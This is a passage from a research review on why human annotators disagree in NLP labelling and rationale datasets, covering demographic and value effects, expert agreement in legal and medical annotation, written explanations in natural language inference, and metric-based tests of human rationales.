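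Whether researchers find a difference between groups also depends on how they treat individuals. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites the POPQUORN dataset as evidence that demographics explain a substantial part of the variation in labels. But when *Who and What?* reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, it found no clear effect of any demographic characteristic on its own. Unlike the original analysis, the reanalysis allowed each annotator to be generally strict or lenient. Each person gave about 50 offensiveness ratings, so if an analysis ignores who gave each rating, a single very lenient older man can look like strong evidence about older men. The reanalysis also deliberately shrinks small effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones.

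Other recent studies mostly find detectable but small differences. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for posts about US elections. The strongest association was between annotators' political ideology and their use of the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a study of sexism labels, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. Gender had no significant effect, but ethnicity and region did.

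A statistically significant difference between groups may have little effect on agreement. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled comments about COVID-19 vaccination. The groups differed significantly in how they labelled the subject of a comment (p < 0.001). Yet on that task, people from different groups agreed about as well as annotators did in general, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.51 for each pair of groups and 0.51 overall.

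The best counterargument is that averages can hide differences between groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, point out that groups may disagree in opposite directions on different comments. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, their average ratings over both can be identical. The researchers therefore check, for each comment, whether opinions are less polarised within real groups than within random groups of the same size. In four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety, gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation.

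They also found that many datasets have too few annotators per comment for this kind of analysis. They estimate that up to 20 are needed, and Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had only six. When a comment had only five annotators, some polarisation could not be attributed to any possible grouping of them.

The dispute partly reflects the choice of task. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, demographics do not consistently explain differences in sentiment labels or in judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, but they have larger effects on socially charged tasks such as judging toxicity. This makes the result for young Black annotators more surprising, because it comes from film and product reviews. The survey's findings also suggest that hate speech would be a better place to look for differences in rationales.

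### Group differences and value differences

A difference between groups would still not show that the groups have different values. Few studies measure values directly, but *D3CODE* (2024), by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, does. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries, rated how offensive online comments were and filled in a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care for others, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

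Davani and colleagues calculated the group association index for eight world regions. It was highest for sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), and was 1.00 for what they call the Sinosphere, which includes China. But agreement was low in every region. North Americans agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.14 and with everyone else at 0.11, a statistically significant difference, but two North Americans would still often disagree.

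The researchers also sorted people into six clusters by their answers to the moral questionnaire. If shared values made people judge comments alike, the index should be well above 1 in most clusters. It was 1.46 in one, the highest of any group in the study, but between 0.97 and 1.05 in four others. In the cluster whose members agreed least with the moral statements, it was 0.75, perhaps because people may reject the same statements for different reasons.

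There is better evidence for the importance of care, the concern for protecting others from harm. *Who and What?* split the D3CODE annotators randomly into two equal groups and analysed each separately. Care was the only characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both groups; age, gender and region had no such effect. This suggests that researchers who want to study values should measure them rather than infer them from demographics. But about half of the effects in the analysis appeared in only one group, although the two groups were similar and rated the same comments.

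Familiarity with the material is a common alternative to values as an explanation for group differences. In D3CODE, people could say that they did not understand a comment. Women did so more often than men (5% against 3%), and people over 50 slightly more often than younger people. The rate was 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe but 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. North Americans seem unlikely to understand English comments less well than people in those last two regions, so groups may also differ in how willing they are to admit confusion. D3CODE excluded these answers before comparing ratings, but the data still included ratings from people who misunderstood a comment without realising it or did not want to say so.

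Dialect can have a similar effect. Sap and colleagues asked annotators to rate harmless posts in African American English, and more conservative annotators tended to rate them as more offensive. These ratings could reflect a negative attitude to Black people, dislike of informal language or a misunderstanding of particular phrases. An annotator asked for a rationale might mark the same word in all three cases.

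The way researchers assign texts to annotators can also create an apparent difference. In another dataset, *Who and What?* found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to comments with many non-standard words. More Hindu annotators had happened to receive such comments, and they had tended to rate those particular comments as not hateful.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that language may explain their own results. The film reviews come from a website whose informal style is popular with younger people, and earlier research had found grammatical differences between age groups. Their study collected annotators' demographics but did not measure their values, so the data cannot show whether values played any part.

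Suppose a film review mentions a "great cast" and says the soundtrack "goes hard", which is slang for praise. A young annotator marks "goes hard" as a reason for the positive label, while an older one who doesn't know the slang marks only "great cast". They could differ this way on hundreds of reviews without disagreeing about what makes a film good. If someone explained the slang, the older annotator would probably mark "goes hard" too.

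## Case studies of expert annotators

If people mark different words because some of them know less, like the reader who missed the slang, experts should mark the same ones. Law looks like a field where they would, because lawyers share a training and written rules about which facts count. *From Dissonance to Insights* tests this on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Earlier datasets from this court usually had one expert per case. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021), for example, a single lawyer picked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases, so nobody could tell whether another lawyer would have picked the same ones.

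The newer dataset, RaVE, has two annotators. One had worked at the court as a case lawyer, and the other was a visiting professor of law who had been a trainee there. They refined the guidelines together on 10 pilot cases, then separately read the facts of 40 more, which averaged 2,764 words per case. Applicants often allege several violations, so the annotators marked the facts relevant to each article, which gave 76 pairs of case and article. They also predicted the court's decision on each pair.

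The two specialists agreed only weakly on which words to mark. Kappa, calculated word by word without common words like "the", ranged from −0.03 to 0.56 and averaged 0.24. Crowdworkers agreed more on toxic comments, but those texts are far shorter. The difference in how much the specialists marked explains little of their disagreement. One marked an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373. If the longer rationale had always included every word of the shorter one, token-F1 for rationales of these lengths would have been 0.87.

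The average slightly understates agreement, because in three pairs neither specialist found anything relevant. Kappa is undefined when both rationales are empty, and the highest score for any pair was 0.56, which shows that the researchers did not count these three as perfect agreement. If they counted them as 0, scoring them as 1 instead would raise the average to about 0.28.

### Why the specialists disagreed

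The researchers divide the sources of disagreement into the data and the annotators. In the data, the law may allow several interpretations (the Convention is deliberately abstract so that it can fit many situations), the court's staff may have described the facts unclearly, or the annotators may lack context. Annotators may also disagree because of carelessness or a poor interface, subjective judgement, or change over time, including changes in case law.

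They could not measure these sources directly, so they chose proxies for four of them and checked whether kappa was lower where a proxy was present.

| Suspected source | Stand-in | Kappa without it | Kappa with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law open to interpretation | The judges' vote was split | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
| Law open to interpretation | The court listed the case as a "key case" | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |
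| Missing context | The court's metadata omitted the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 | 0.000008 |
| Missing context | The allegation concerned Article 6 | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| Unclear description | More paragraphs | correlation of −0.269 | | 0.019 |
| Subjectivity | The specialists predicted different outcomes | direction unclear | | 0.038 |
| Subjectivity | They differed in how well they knew the case | no clear difference | | 0.651 |

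The researchers conclude that missing context was the main cause. The court's database tends to record only the main allegation, so they took an allegation's omission as a sign that it was subsidiary. They had restored the omitted allegations by hand, so the specialists saw them, but nobody told the specialists which ones were subsidiary. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, has many parts, and the specialists knew only that the applicant had invoked it. A series of adjourned hearings matters a great deal if the complaint is about delay, but probably not if it is about a biased judge, so two specialists who assume different complaints will mark different facts.

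This is plausible, and the specialists asked for more detailed information. The result for omitted allegations is also strong. Weak factual support for some of these allegations might partly explain it, since at least one specialist marked nothing in six of the 76 pairs. But the averages imply that about 15 pairs had omitted allegations. Even if those six pairs were all among them and scored 0, the others would average only about 0.14.

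The other results are less secure. The researchers ran seven tests and treated the 76 pairs as independent, although many came from the same case. With a standard correction for seven tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.007 to be significant, and only the results for omitted allegations and split votes meet that threshold.

Missing context also explains less of the disagreement than the researchers suggest. Kappa was only 0.278 even where the database recorded the allegation, so excluding the other pairs raises the average by just 0.04. More detail about the complaints might have improved agreement even where the allegation was recorded. Researchers could test this by giving some specialists the exact complaint and others only the article, then comparing agreement within each group.

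The number of paragraphs accounts for about 7% of the variation in kappa. The specialists said that repeated descriptions of events made marking harder, even though the guidelines had a rule for them. Annotators were to mark one example if the repetition only showed that something happened regularly, but every instance if the repetition was itself legally decisive. They therefore had to decide whether it was legally decisive, a kind of question lawyers disagree about.

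### Split votes and differing predictions

The researchers expected the specialists to agree less on cases that had divided the judges, but they agreed more. The proposed explanation is that the law was uncertain when the judges voted but was settled by the time the specialists annotated the cases.

The law had little time to settle, because the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the paper from 2023. Even if it had settled, these cases would be only as clear as the ones the judges decided unanimously, yet agreement was considerably higher on these cases. A better explanation may be that a split vote is a poor sign of uncertain law. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, studied the votes on 17,604 pairs of case and article from the same court. About 7% were split, and a single judge dissented in around 60% of the split votes by seven-judge panels. They attribute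 the splits mainly to the social and political context of the cases. Judges can also agree on which facts matter but disagree about how much weight to give them, and such disagreement is no reason to expect specialists to mark different facts.

The paper contradicts itself on whether the specialists agreed more about the facts when they predicted different outcomes. The text says they did. But it also says that pairs with the same prediction were coded 1, and the average kappa was 0.341 for pairs coded 1 and 0.225 for pairs coded 0, which would mean they agreed more when their predictions matched. The overall average of 0.24 implies that only about ten of the 76 pairs were coded 1. The specialists are unlikely to have made the same prediction in so few pairs, so the mistake is probably in the description of the coding. Until the researchers confirm this, it is safer not to draw any conclusion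 from the result.

### What two annotators and 40 cases can establish

RaVE shows that two well-qualified people can follow guidelines they helped to write and still mark largely different words. The figure of 0.24 is fairly precise for these two people. The individual kappas have a standard deviation of roughly 0.15, so even if we count each of the 40 cases as a single observation, the margin of error is about 0.05.

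With only two specialists, even more cases would not show how well specialists in general agree. A third might have agreed closely with one of them or with neither. Neither specialist marked the same case twice, so we don't know how stable their choices were. Both co-wrote the paper and helped develop the taxonomy, so their account of why they disagreed is informed but not independent.

In *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021), five legal experts read 56 cases from the Supreme Court of India with the final decision removed. They predicted the outcome of each case and marked the sentences that explained their prediction. They agreed well on the outcomes (kappa of 0.82), and each expert's predictions matched the court's decision in 89% to 98% of cases.

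The five experts differed more in how much they thought an explanation should include. Three looked at both the substance of the law and procedural questions, such as whether a lower court had jurisdiction. The other two often marked only the minimum that led to the decision. An expert from the first group and one from the second had an overlap of 0.91, measured as the shared text divided by the length of the shorter explanation, so the longer explanation contained nearly all of the shorter one. If there had been only two annotators, one from each group, this difference in scope could have looked like a disagreement about the law.

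### Models compared with experts

The RaVE study also compared the specialists with six BERT-based models trained to predict the court's decisions, using Integrated Gradients to find the words each model relied on. The models' agreement with the specialists, measured by kappa, was 0.11 to 0.12 for one specialist and 0.09 to 0.10 for the other. This was about half the specialists' agreement with each other, which was itself low.

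Three of the models also read the text of the relevant article. This raised their F1 score for predicting decisions from about 66% to 74%, but their agreement with the specialists (kappa) rose by less than 0.005. The researchers say that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons". This caution is justified because Integrated Gradients could have misidentified the words the models relied on. The models are also several generations old.

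Models that predict better sometimes also agree more with experts. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) retrained two models on Indian legal texts and compared them with the five experts of Malik and colleagues. Both models predicted decisions better than before, and one agreed more with four of the experts while the other agreed more with all five. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) identified misleading cues with the help of experts and trained models to ignore them, which brought the models closer to expert rationales.

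A model's low agreement with one expert is hard to interpret without a second expert to compare. In *VECHR* (Xu, Staufer and colleagues, 2023), models had to recognise why the Court of Human Rights considered an applicant vulnerable, for example because of detention or migration. The models' kappa with an expert's marks was between 0.02 and 0.11, but each case had only one annotator. In *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025), two clinicians and two language models listed the events in five case reports. The clinicians matched each other at 0.68, while the better model matched one of them at 0.77 and the other at 0.66.

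Experts can also judge a model's rationale directly. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, took ten cases in which the Court of Human Rights had found a violation. One expert marked the passages that supported this finding, and two automatic methods extracted model rationales. A second expert, who saw only the extracted words, decided whether they supported the finding and whether they were enough to establish it. One method's rationales failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other's in seven.

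The second expert found the first expert's passages far more sufficient than the models'. Many of the model rationales were meaningless fragments, such as "000 . 8 . on 28". Only the second expert judged the rationales, and there were few cases, but this expert did not penalise the models for choosing different passages from the first expert, so differences between lawyers cannot explain these failures.

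### Narrower questions and second looks

Experts seem to agree more when the question is narrower. For *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), pairs of legal experts read the facts of Indian criminal cases and marked the passages that made one of seven sections of the penal code apply. They marked one passage, in which several men attack a farmer with axes, as evidence for both murder and rioting. The experts' marks had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.79. ROUGE-L measures overlap based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

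This figure is not comparable with RaVE's kappa, because ROUGE-L does not correct for chance. The PROSLEX experts also chose cases in which the court had upheld the charge, so they knew what they had to justify. Even so, the overlap was below 0.75 in about 37% of cases, which then went to a senior expert. Above that threshold, the researchers kept the annotation with the more detailed legal reasoning, so the gold rationales partly reflect a preference for detail.

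Written rules also help annotators agree in medicine, but only to a limited extent. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), annotators used 15 main rules to mark outcomes reported in clinical trial abstracts. Average kappa was 0.75 with the first version of the guidelines and 0.74 with an expanded version, although the two versions were tested on different collections of abstracts. Deciding what counts as an outcome is also easier than deciding which facts justify a legal decision.

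In *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional medical coders assigned billing codes to hospital records and marked the evidence for each code. One team had to mark enough evidence to support each code, and the other had to mark all of it. Initial agreement (alpha) was 0.53 for the first team and 0.24 for the second, though one of the second team's two coders was inexperienced.

The coders then reviewed each other's work, and a supervisor decided any remaining disputes. Alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The coders had often marked the same evidence in different parts of a record, and some had included optional codes that others left out. Cheng and colleagues argue that such cases should count as agreement. That is reasonable when the same evidence appears in two places, because that evidence is clearly redundant. But the test covered only three patients' records, and the supervisor's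 decisions would have raised alpha even if the coders had not changed their minds.

Later users of the data can easily miss the initial disagreement. *Code Like Humans* (2025) uses MDACE to evaluate language models and cites only the agreement after the review, 0.97. Anyone who took that figure as the human reference point would expect a model to match the marks far better than a professional coder working alone does.

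*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of expert disagreements by type. Experts answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed directly on 65% of 500 items. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found that 39% were equivalent answers, 36% were differences of no clinical importance, 8% were clinically significant, and 7% came from ambiguous questions or evidence. The experts were disagreeing about answers, so the proportions could be quite different for disagreements about which words to mark.

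Expertise may help least when the question is about values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether choices in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or did neither. On average, two physicians gave the same answer 59% of the time, with an alpha of 0.53, although all eight had helped to write or approve the cases. Some of them may have read the cases differently, but physicians can also agree about what a treatment will do to a patient and disagree about whether it violates a value. More medical knowledge would not settle that kind of disagreement.

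## Studies in which annotators explain themselves in writing

Marked words show which part of a text an annotator found important, but not why. In an example from *LiTEx*, two people marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", to justify the same label. One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other explained that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Their token-F1 would be a perfect 1, although they relied on different facts and neither marked Alaska.

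People can also mark different words for the same reason. Someone who marks "dull" and someone who marks "the plot was dull" probably have the same complaint about a film, but the token-F1 between their selections is only 0.4.

Some researchers therefore ask annotators to explain their labels in sentences. Annotators can still misreport their motives, as the shoppers with the stockings did, but they at least state which fact they are appealing to. Most of these studies use natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

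### The same label for different reasons

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) presents LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 pairs of sentences. At least ten people annotated each pair. The researchers mostly chose pairs that had divided earlier annotators, so the dataset contains far more disagreement than a random sample would. All five original annotators had given the same label to only 12 of the 122 pairs.

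In an earlier paper on the same data, Jiang and colleagues call an explanation "ecologically valid" if the person who wrote it also chose the label. The explanations in e-SNLI are not ecologically valid, because the researchers supplied the labels. Even an ecologically valid explanation may be one that the annotator made up after choosing the label. LiveNLI's instructions may even have encouraged this by asking for new information and telling annotators not to write merely that one thing doesn't imply another.

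The explanations show that annotators sometimes disagree because they read the hypothesis as answering different questions. In one example, the premise is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this view. Some annotators considered whether "most pundits" amounts to a very large following, and one pointed out that there might be only three pundits. Others accepted that he had a very large following and asked whether air strikes were the reason. Two people chose "neutral", one mainly because of the size of the following and the other because of its cause.

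Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases, in about 13% of the pairs, where annotators gave very different explanations for the same label. In one, the premise is a complaint about being sick of winter and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose "contradiction" because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants in winter probably loves summer.

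Outright mistakes seem to have been rare. Only six responses, on three of the pairs, had explanations showing that the annotator had misread the sentences, though the explanations may not reveal every misreading.

### Sorting explanations into types

*LiTEx* sorts explanations into eight types. Six rely on the text, such as the meaning of a word, a logical conflict, or information missing from the premise. The other two rely on knowledge of the world, either simple facts or inferences about what is normal or likely. Two annotators who sorted the same 201 explanations agreed well (kappa 0.86).

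The researchers then applied the types to 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, each with three explanations of the same label. In 61% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one type. The researchers had split some long explanations into parts, but this added only 102 explanations, so at least 51% of the pairs would have had more than one type without it.

This is much higher than LiveNLI's 13%, partly because the types can separate explanations that hardly differ. For example, one premise describes a person "with a pile of coconuts on the ground", and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One annotator wrote that "with" implies "near", which counts as word meaning. Another wrote that a person who is with the coconuts is near them, which counts as an inference from world knowledge. Most people would call these the same reason. Neither percentage is the true one, because the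 share of labels that rest on different reasons depends heavily on how finely we divide reasons.

One of the types covers labels chosen because something is missing from the text. Marking words records these reasons poorly, as with a comment labeled harmless because it contains no insult. In another example, an annotator chose "neutral" because the hypothesis places a railing in front of a frozen lake and the premise does not mention a lake.

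*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the types to LiveNLI and VariErr, the dataset of 500 sentence pairs with four annotators each. In VariErr, each annotator appealed to missing information in 28% to 44% of their explanations. The annotators also had personal styles of explanation. In LiveNLI, one person drew on inferences about the world in 54% of explanations, while three others did so in 16% to 26%.

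Hong and colleagues tentatively conclude that explanations resemble each other more closely when people give the same type of reason than when they choose the same label. They grouped sentence pairs by how four annotators had split over the label, and scored how similar the explanations were in meaning on a scale up to 100. In VariErr, similarity fell along with agreement on both the label and the type of reason, so it is impossible to tell which kind of agreement matters more. In LiveNLI, pairs that split the annotators two to two had slightly more similar explanations than pairs that split them three to one (55.3 vs. 54.5) and more agreement on the type of reason (0.60 vs. 0.56), despite less agreement on the label. The conclusion depends largely on this one comparison, between groups of 27 and 40 pairs.

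They also found that people who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label, while people who chose the same label often gave different types of reason. The categories partly explain this, since there are eight types of reason but only three labels, and some types nearly determine the label. For example, an annotator who says that the premise doesn't mention something will usually choose "neutral".

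An experiment in *LiTEx* provides a better argument that marks reveal little about reasons. *LiTEx* had GPT-4o explain the labels and measured how similar its explanations were to the human ones. The average similarity was 0.556 when GPT-4o was given only the sentences and label, 0.549 when it was also given the words people had marked, and 0.608 when it was given descriptions and examples of the eight types instead of the marks. GPT-4o is now an old model and may have used the marks badly, but they evidently did not make the human reasons obvious.

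### Four combinations of label and reason

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) counted how often two judgements shared both label and reason, only the label, only the reason, or neither. The study used 225 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis, where the premise was the caption of a photograph. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph itself, explaining their label each time.

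The researchers then compared each person's two explanations for the 170 hypotheses on which the pattern of disagreement had changed, which gave 850 comparisons. A second researcher checked 101 of them and agreed on 89%.

| Label | Reason | Example | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Neutral" both times, because nothing shows the girl's age | 234 (28%) |
| Same | Different | "Contradiction" both times, first because the girl is playing and not learning a new program, then because her parents are not in the photograph | 157 (18%) |
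| Different | Same | "Neutral" because the people could be in Colorado, then "contradiction" because there is no evidence that they are | 14 (2%) |
| Different | Different | "Neutral" because a balloon ride might be a city tour, then "contradiction" because the photograph seems to rule that out | 414 (49%) |

The other 31 explanations were too short or vague to classify. When people kept their label, they changed their reason 40% of the time (157 of 391), which comparing labels alone would miss. But the 40% comes from comparing one person's responses to two kinds of evidence. A person who sees a photograph has new facts to mention, so the figure does not estimate how often two people have different reasons for the same label on the same text. The researchers also left out the 55 hypotheses on which the pattern of disagreement had not changed.

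Riedler and colleagues suggest that cases like the Colorado one may reflect individual views of when a label applies. This seems doubtful here, since the same person applied two different standards. Under the instructions, "contradiction" meant that the hypothesis was definitely false, so a lack of evidence was not enough. The second label looks like a mistake, unless the annotator thought the photograph would have shown that it was Colorado.

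Annotators sometimes draw the boundary between "neutral" and "contradiction" differently. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the premise is about an author's hunches on what goes wrong in managing agencies, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator chose "neutral" because the premise does not say how realistic they were. Another chose "contradiction" because it "was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". Both noticed the same gap in the premise but disagreed about which label it justified.

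Seeing the photographs, which gave people more context, also reduced disagreement for 63 hypotheses but increased it for 85, with no clear change on average. In one case where it rose, all five people had chosen "neutral" when the premise was "A man, a gun, and a dog" and the hypothesis was that a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photograph, one chose "entailment" because the man was hunting, two chose "contradiction" because he was shooting and not posing, and two stayed with "neutral". The legal specialists in RaVE may well have disagreed because they lacked context, but adding context can also give people more to disagree about.

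### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation by asking annotators to reconsider their reasons. Four annotators, including one of the researchers, first gave each of the 500 pairs one or more labels and wrote a sentence to explain each label, producing 1,933 explanations.

At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

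One pair shows how the method reveals an annotator's mistake. The premise is that the Jesuits made little effort to convert people in Asia, and the hypothesis is that they helped to convert them. One annotator chose both "contradiction" and "entailment", and explained the second by writing that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". This explanation has nothing to do with Jesuits, and all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected it.

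The table shows what remained when the researchers kept only the explanations that passed each test.

| Explanations kept | Number | Different labels | Labels per pair | Alpha for labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by the person who wrote them | 1,712 (89%) | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three | 1,601 (83%) | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

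The researchers counted 129 of the 878 labels (15%) as errors under their definition. They also report that annotators identified errors of their own in 188 of the 500 pairs. This must be a looser count, since 129 labels cannot cover 188 pairs. It presumably includes every pair in which an annotator rejected one of their own explanations.

Agreement rose after each test, but deleting labels that other annotators reject would raise agreement even if those labels were not mistakes. The number of labels per pair is more informative. Pairs still had 1.28 labels on average after the stricter test, so annotators accepted explanations for two incompatible labels on some pairs.

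### What self-validation proves

When annotators reject their own explanation, that is good evidence that something was wrong with it, but they may also have changed their minds. In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator first chose "contradiction" because the price in the premise is in cents, not dollars. In the second round, this annotator could also read a colleague's explanation that the premise gives only the lowest price, and rejected their own explanation. Two of the other annotators still accepted the rejected explanation. The colleague's argument is better, so "error" seems fair here, but the same procedure could lead someone to abandon a reasonable minority view. Having annotators judge their own explanations before they see anyone else's would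 separate the two effects.

When annotators later accept their own explanations, this shows that the reasons still seem good to them, but not that those reasons led them to choose the label. Someone who picked a label on a hunch and then invented a justification could sincerely accept that justification a month later. This matters mainly if researchers treat the explanations as a record of how annotators chose labels rather than as claims about what supports the labels.

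People can also accept a bad reason twice, like the person who twice mislabelled the claim about vitamin D. The other annotators' judgements provide a partial check on this, and they often differed from self-validation. Of the 100 labels that received the fewest acceptances from other people, only 47 were errors by the researchers' definition, because for the other 53 somebody still accepted their own explanation.

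The number of errors also depends on how strict the annotators are. Chew and colleagues reanalysed VariErr and found that the chance of rejecting one's own explanation varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between sentence pairs. In their model, an annotator one standard deviation above the average would reject about 21% of their own explanations, and an annotator one standard deviation below it would reject about 2%. These figures are rough because they come from only four annotators.

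Annotators who rejected more of their own explanations seem to have done so mainly because they were stricter judges, rather than more careless writers. Across all the judgements in the second round, the results varied a lot with who was judging (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale) and very little with who had written the explanation (0.13). A label from a lenient annotator is therefore more likely to count as legitimate variation than the same label from a strict one.

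Chew and colleagues also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous pairs. We would expect this if ambiguous sentences have several defensible readings, but an explanation may also be harder to fault when the sentence is unclear. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the idea of legitimate variation better than that of a single truth, but call this evidence rather than proof, because two annotators can also agree consistently when they share a bad habit, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences.

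Other researchers use VariErr to develop automatic ways of finding errors. In *EVADE* (2025), language models both write and judge explanations for VariErr's sentence pairs. This might find mistakes with little human work, but we can't tell from a model's judgment whether the person who chose a label would still defend it.

### Reading, knowledge, label boundaries and values

Almost none of the variation these studies identified concerns values. A LiveNLI researcher sorted the dataset's 122 pairs by the causes of disagreement that the explanations revealed, and a pair could have several. In at least 46 pairs, people differed over what was likely, given what they knew about the world. In at least 37 they differed over the meaning of a word, and in 28 over which question the hypothesis was meant to answer. The smaller categories, such as whether two phrases refer to the same thing, also concern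 how people read the sentences.

The largest category mixes differences in knowledge with differences over when a label applies. One premise says that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis says that thousands of people come to see them. Some annotators chose "entailment" because museums usually attract many visitors, and others chose "neutral" because the premise gives no number. The two groups may have agreed about museums but disagreed about how likely something must be to count as true. LiveNLI asked whether the hypothesis was "most likely" true, while Riedler and colleagues asked whether it was "definitely" true, so an annotator with the same opinion about museums could choose a different label in each study.

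These results show that people can have different reasons without having different values. They do not show how often values matter in judgements of sexism or hate speech, because most of the sentences describe everyday scenes or plain facts. The categories would also fail to capture a difference in values. In one pair that Jiang and colleagues used to test language models, a speaker worries that parents who use day care miss out on bonding with their children, and the hypothesis is "The day care is perfect for the children." Someone who believes that small children belong at home might well call this false, but neither the eight types nor LiveNLI's list of causes has a category for that belief.

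## Tests of whether human rationales pick out the words that matter

The evidence so far comes from people marking words, explaining their choices or judging each other's explanations. A check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the rationale would be more convincing. One such check is to give a trained model only the marked words and see whether it still predicts the same label. If people marked the words that matter, the model should do well with those words and badly without them.

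In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan ran this check on six datasets. They used the two measures that ERASER applies to model rationales, defined so that higher is better:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the marked words))

Here p is the model's probability for the label it predicts from the full text. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a review being negative when given the full text, 85% when given the marked words alone, and 75% when given the unmarked words alone. Sufficiency is then 0.90 and comprehensiveness is 0.20.

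These figures are hard to interpret because a model also predicts something when it sees no text at all. Suppose it is still 55% sure of "negative" then. Deleting the whole review lowers its confidence by only 0.40, so a drop of 0.20 is half of what deleting everything would achieve. Carton and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the drop for an empty text, and limit the results to between 0 and 1:

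corrected sufficiency = 1 − (p(full text) − p(marked words only)) / (p(full text) − p(no text)) = 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75

corrected comprehensiveness = (p(full text) − p(text without the marked words)) / (p(full text) − p(no text)) = 0.20/0.40 = 0.50

The correction matters most in a dataset of Wikipedia comments used to detect personal attacks. One harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one", has an empty rationale. Its uncorrected sufficiency was 0.971, only because the model predicts "no attack" by default.

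### Why a human rationale can fail

Human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, comprehensiveness before correction was only about 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler classifiers. Perhaps a model that uses context more is affected more when it is removed. The same marked words get different scores from different models, so the score depends on the model as well as the rationale. RoBERTa's scores also kept changing during training after its accuracy had levelled off.

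Sometimes a human rationale has low sufficiency because the annotator left out something important. In one fact-checking example, the claim gives the release year of the album *No Way Out*, but the rationale omits the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In another case, the model seems to be at fault. One sentence says a man "sits" on a couch, and the other has him "laying" on it. The annotator marked those two words, which would be enough for most people to see the contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002, apparently because the model had not learned that the words conflict.

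The metric can also be flawed, as with the empty rationale. More generally, a few isolated words look nothing like the texts a model was trained on, so its output on them may mean little. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used this to greatly raise a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

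Similar sufficiency scores, which are based on the model's confidence, went with opposite changes in accuracy. For questions about a passage, sufficiency was 0.85, yet RoBERTa answered more accurately from the rationales than from the full passages. For short film review snippets, sufficiency was almost the same, but RoBERTa was less accurate with the rationales. When Carton and colleagues also trained the model on rationales alone, it did better on rationales in four of the six datasets, and in three of those it beat the ordinary model reading full texts.

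This last result may partly reflect clues that annotators left by accident. They knew the label when they marked the words, and they marked differently depending on the label. In e-SNLI, they marked close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral ones. A model trained on the marked words could learn to infer the label from how much people had marked.

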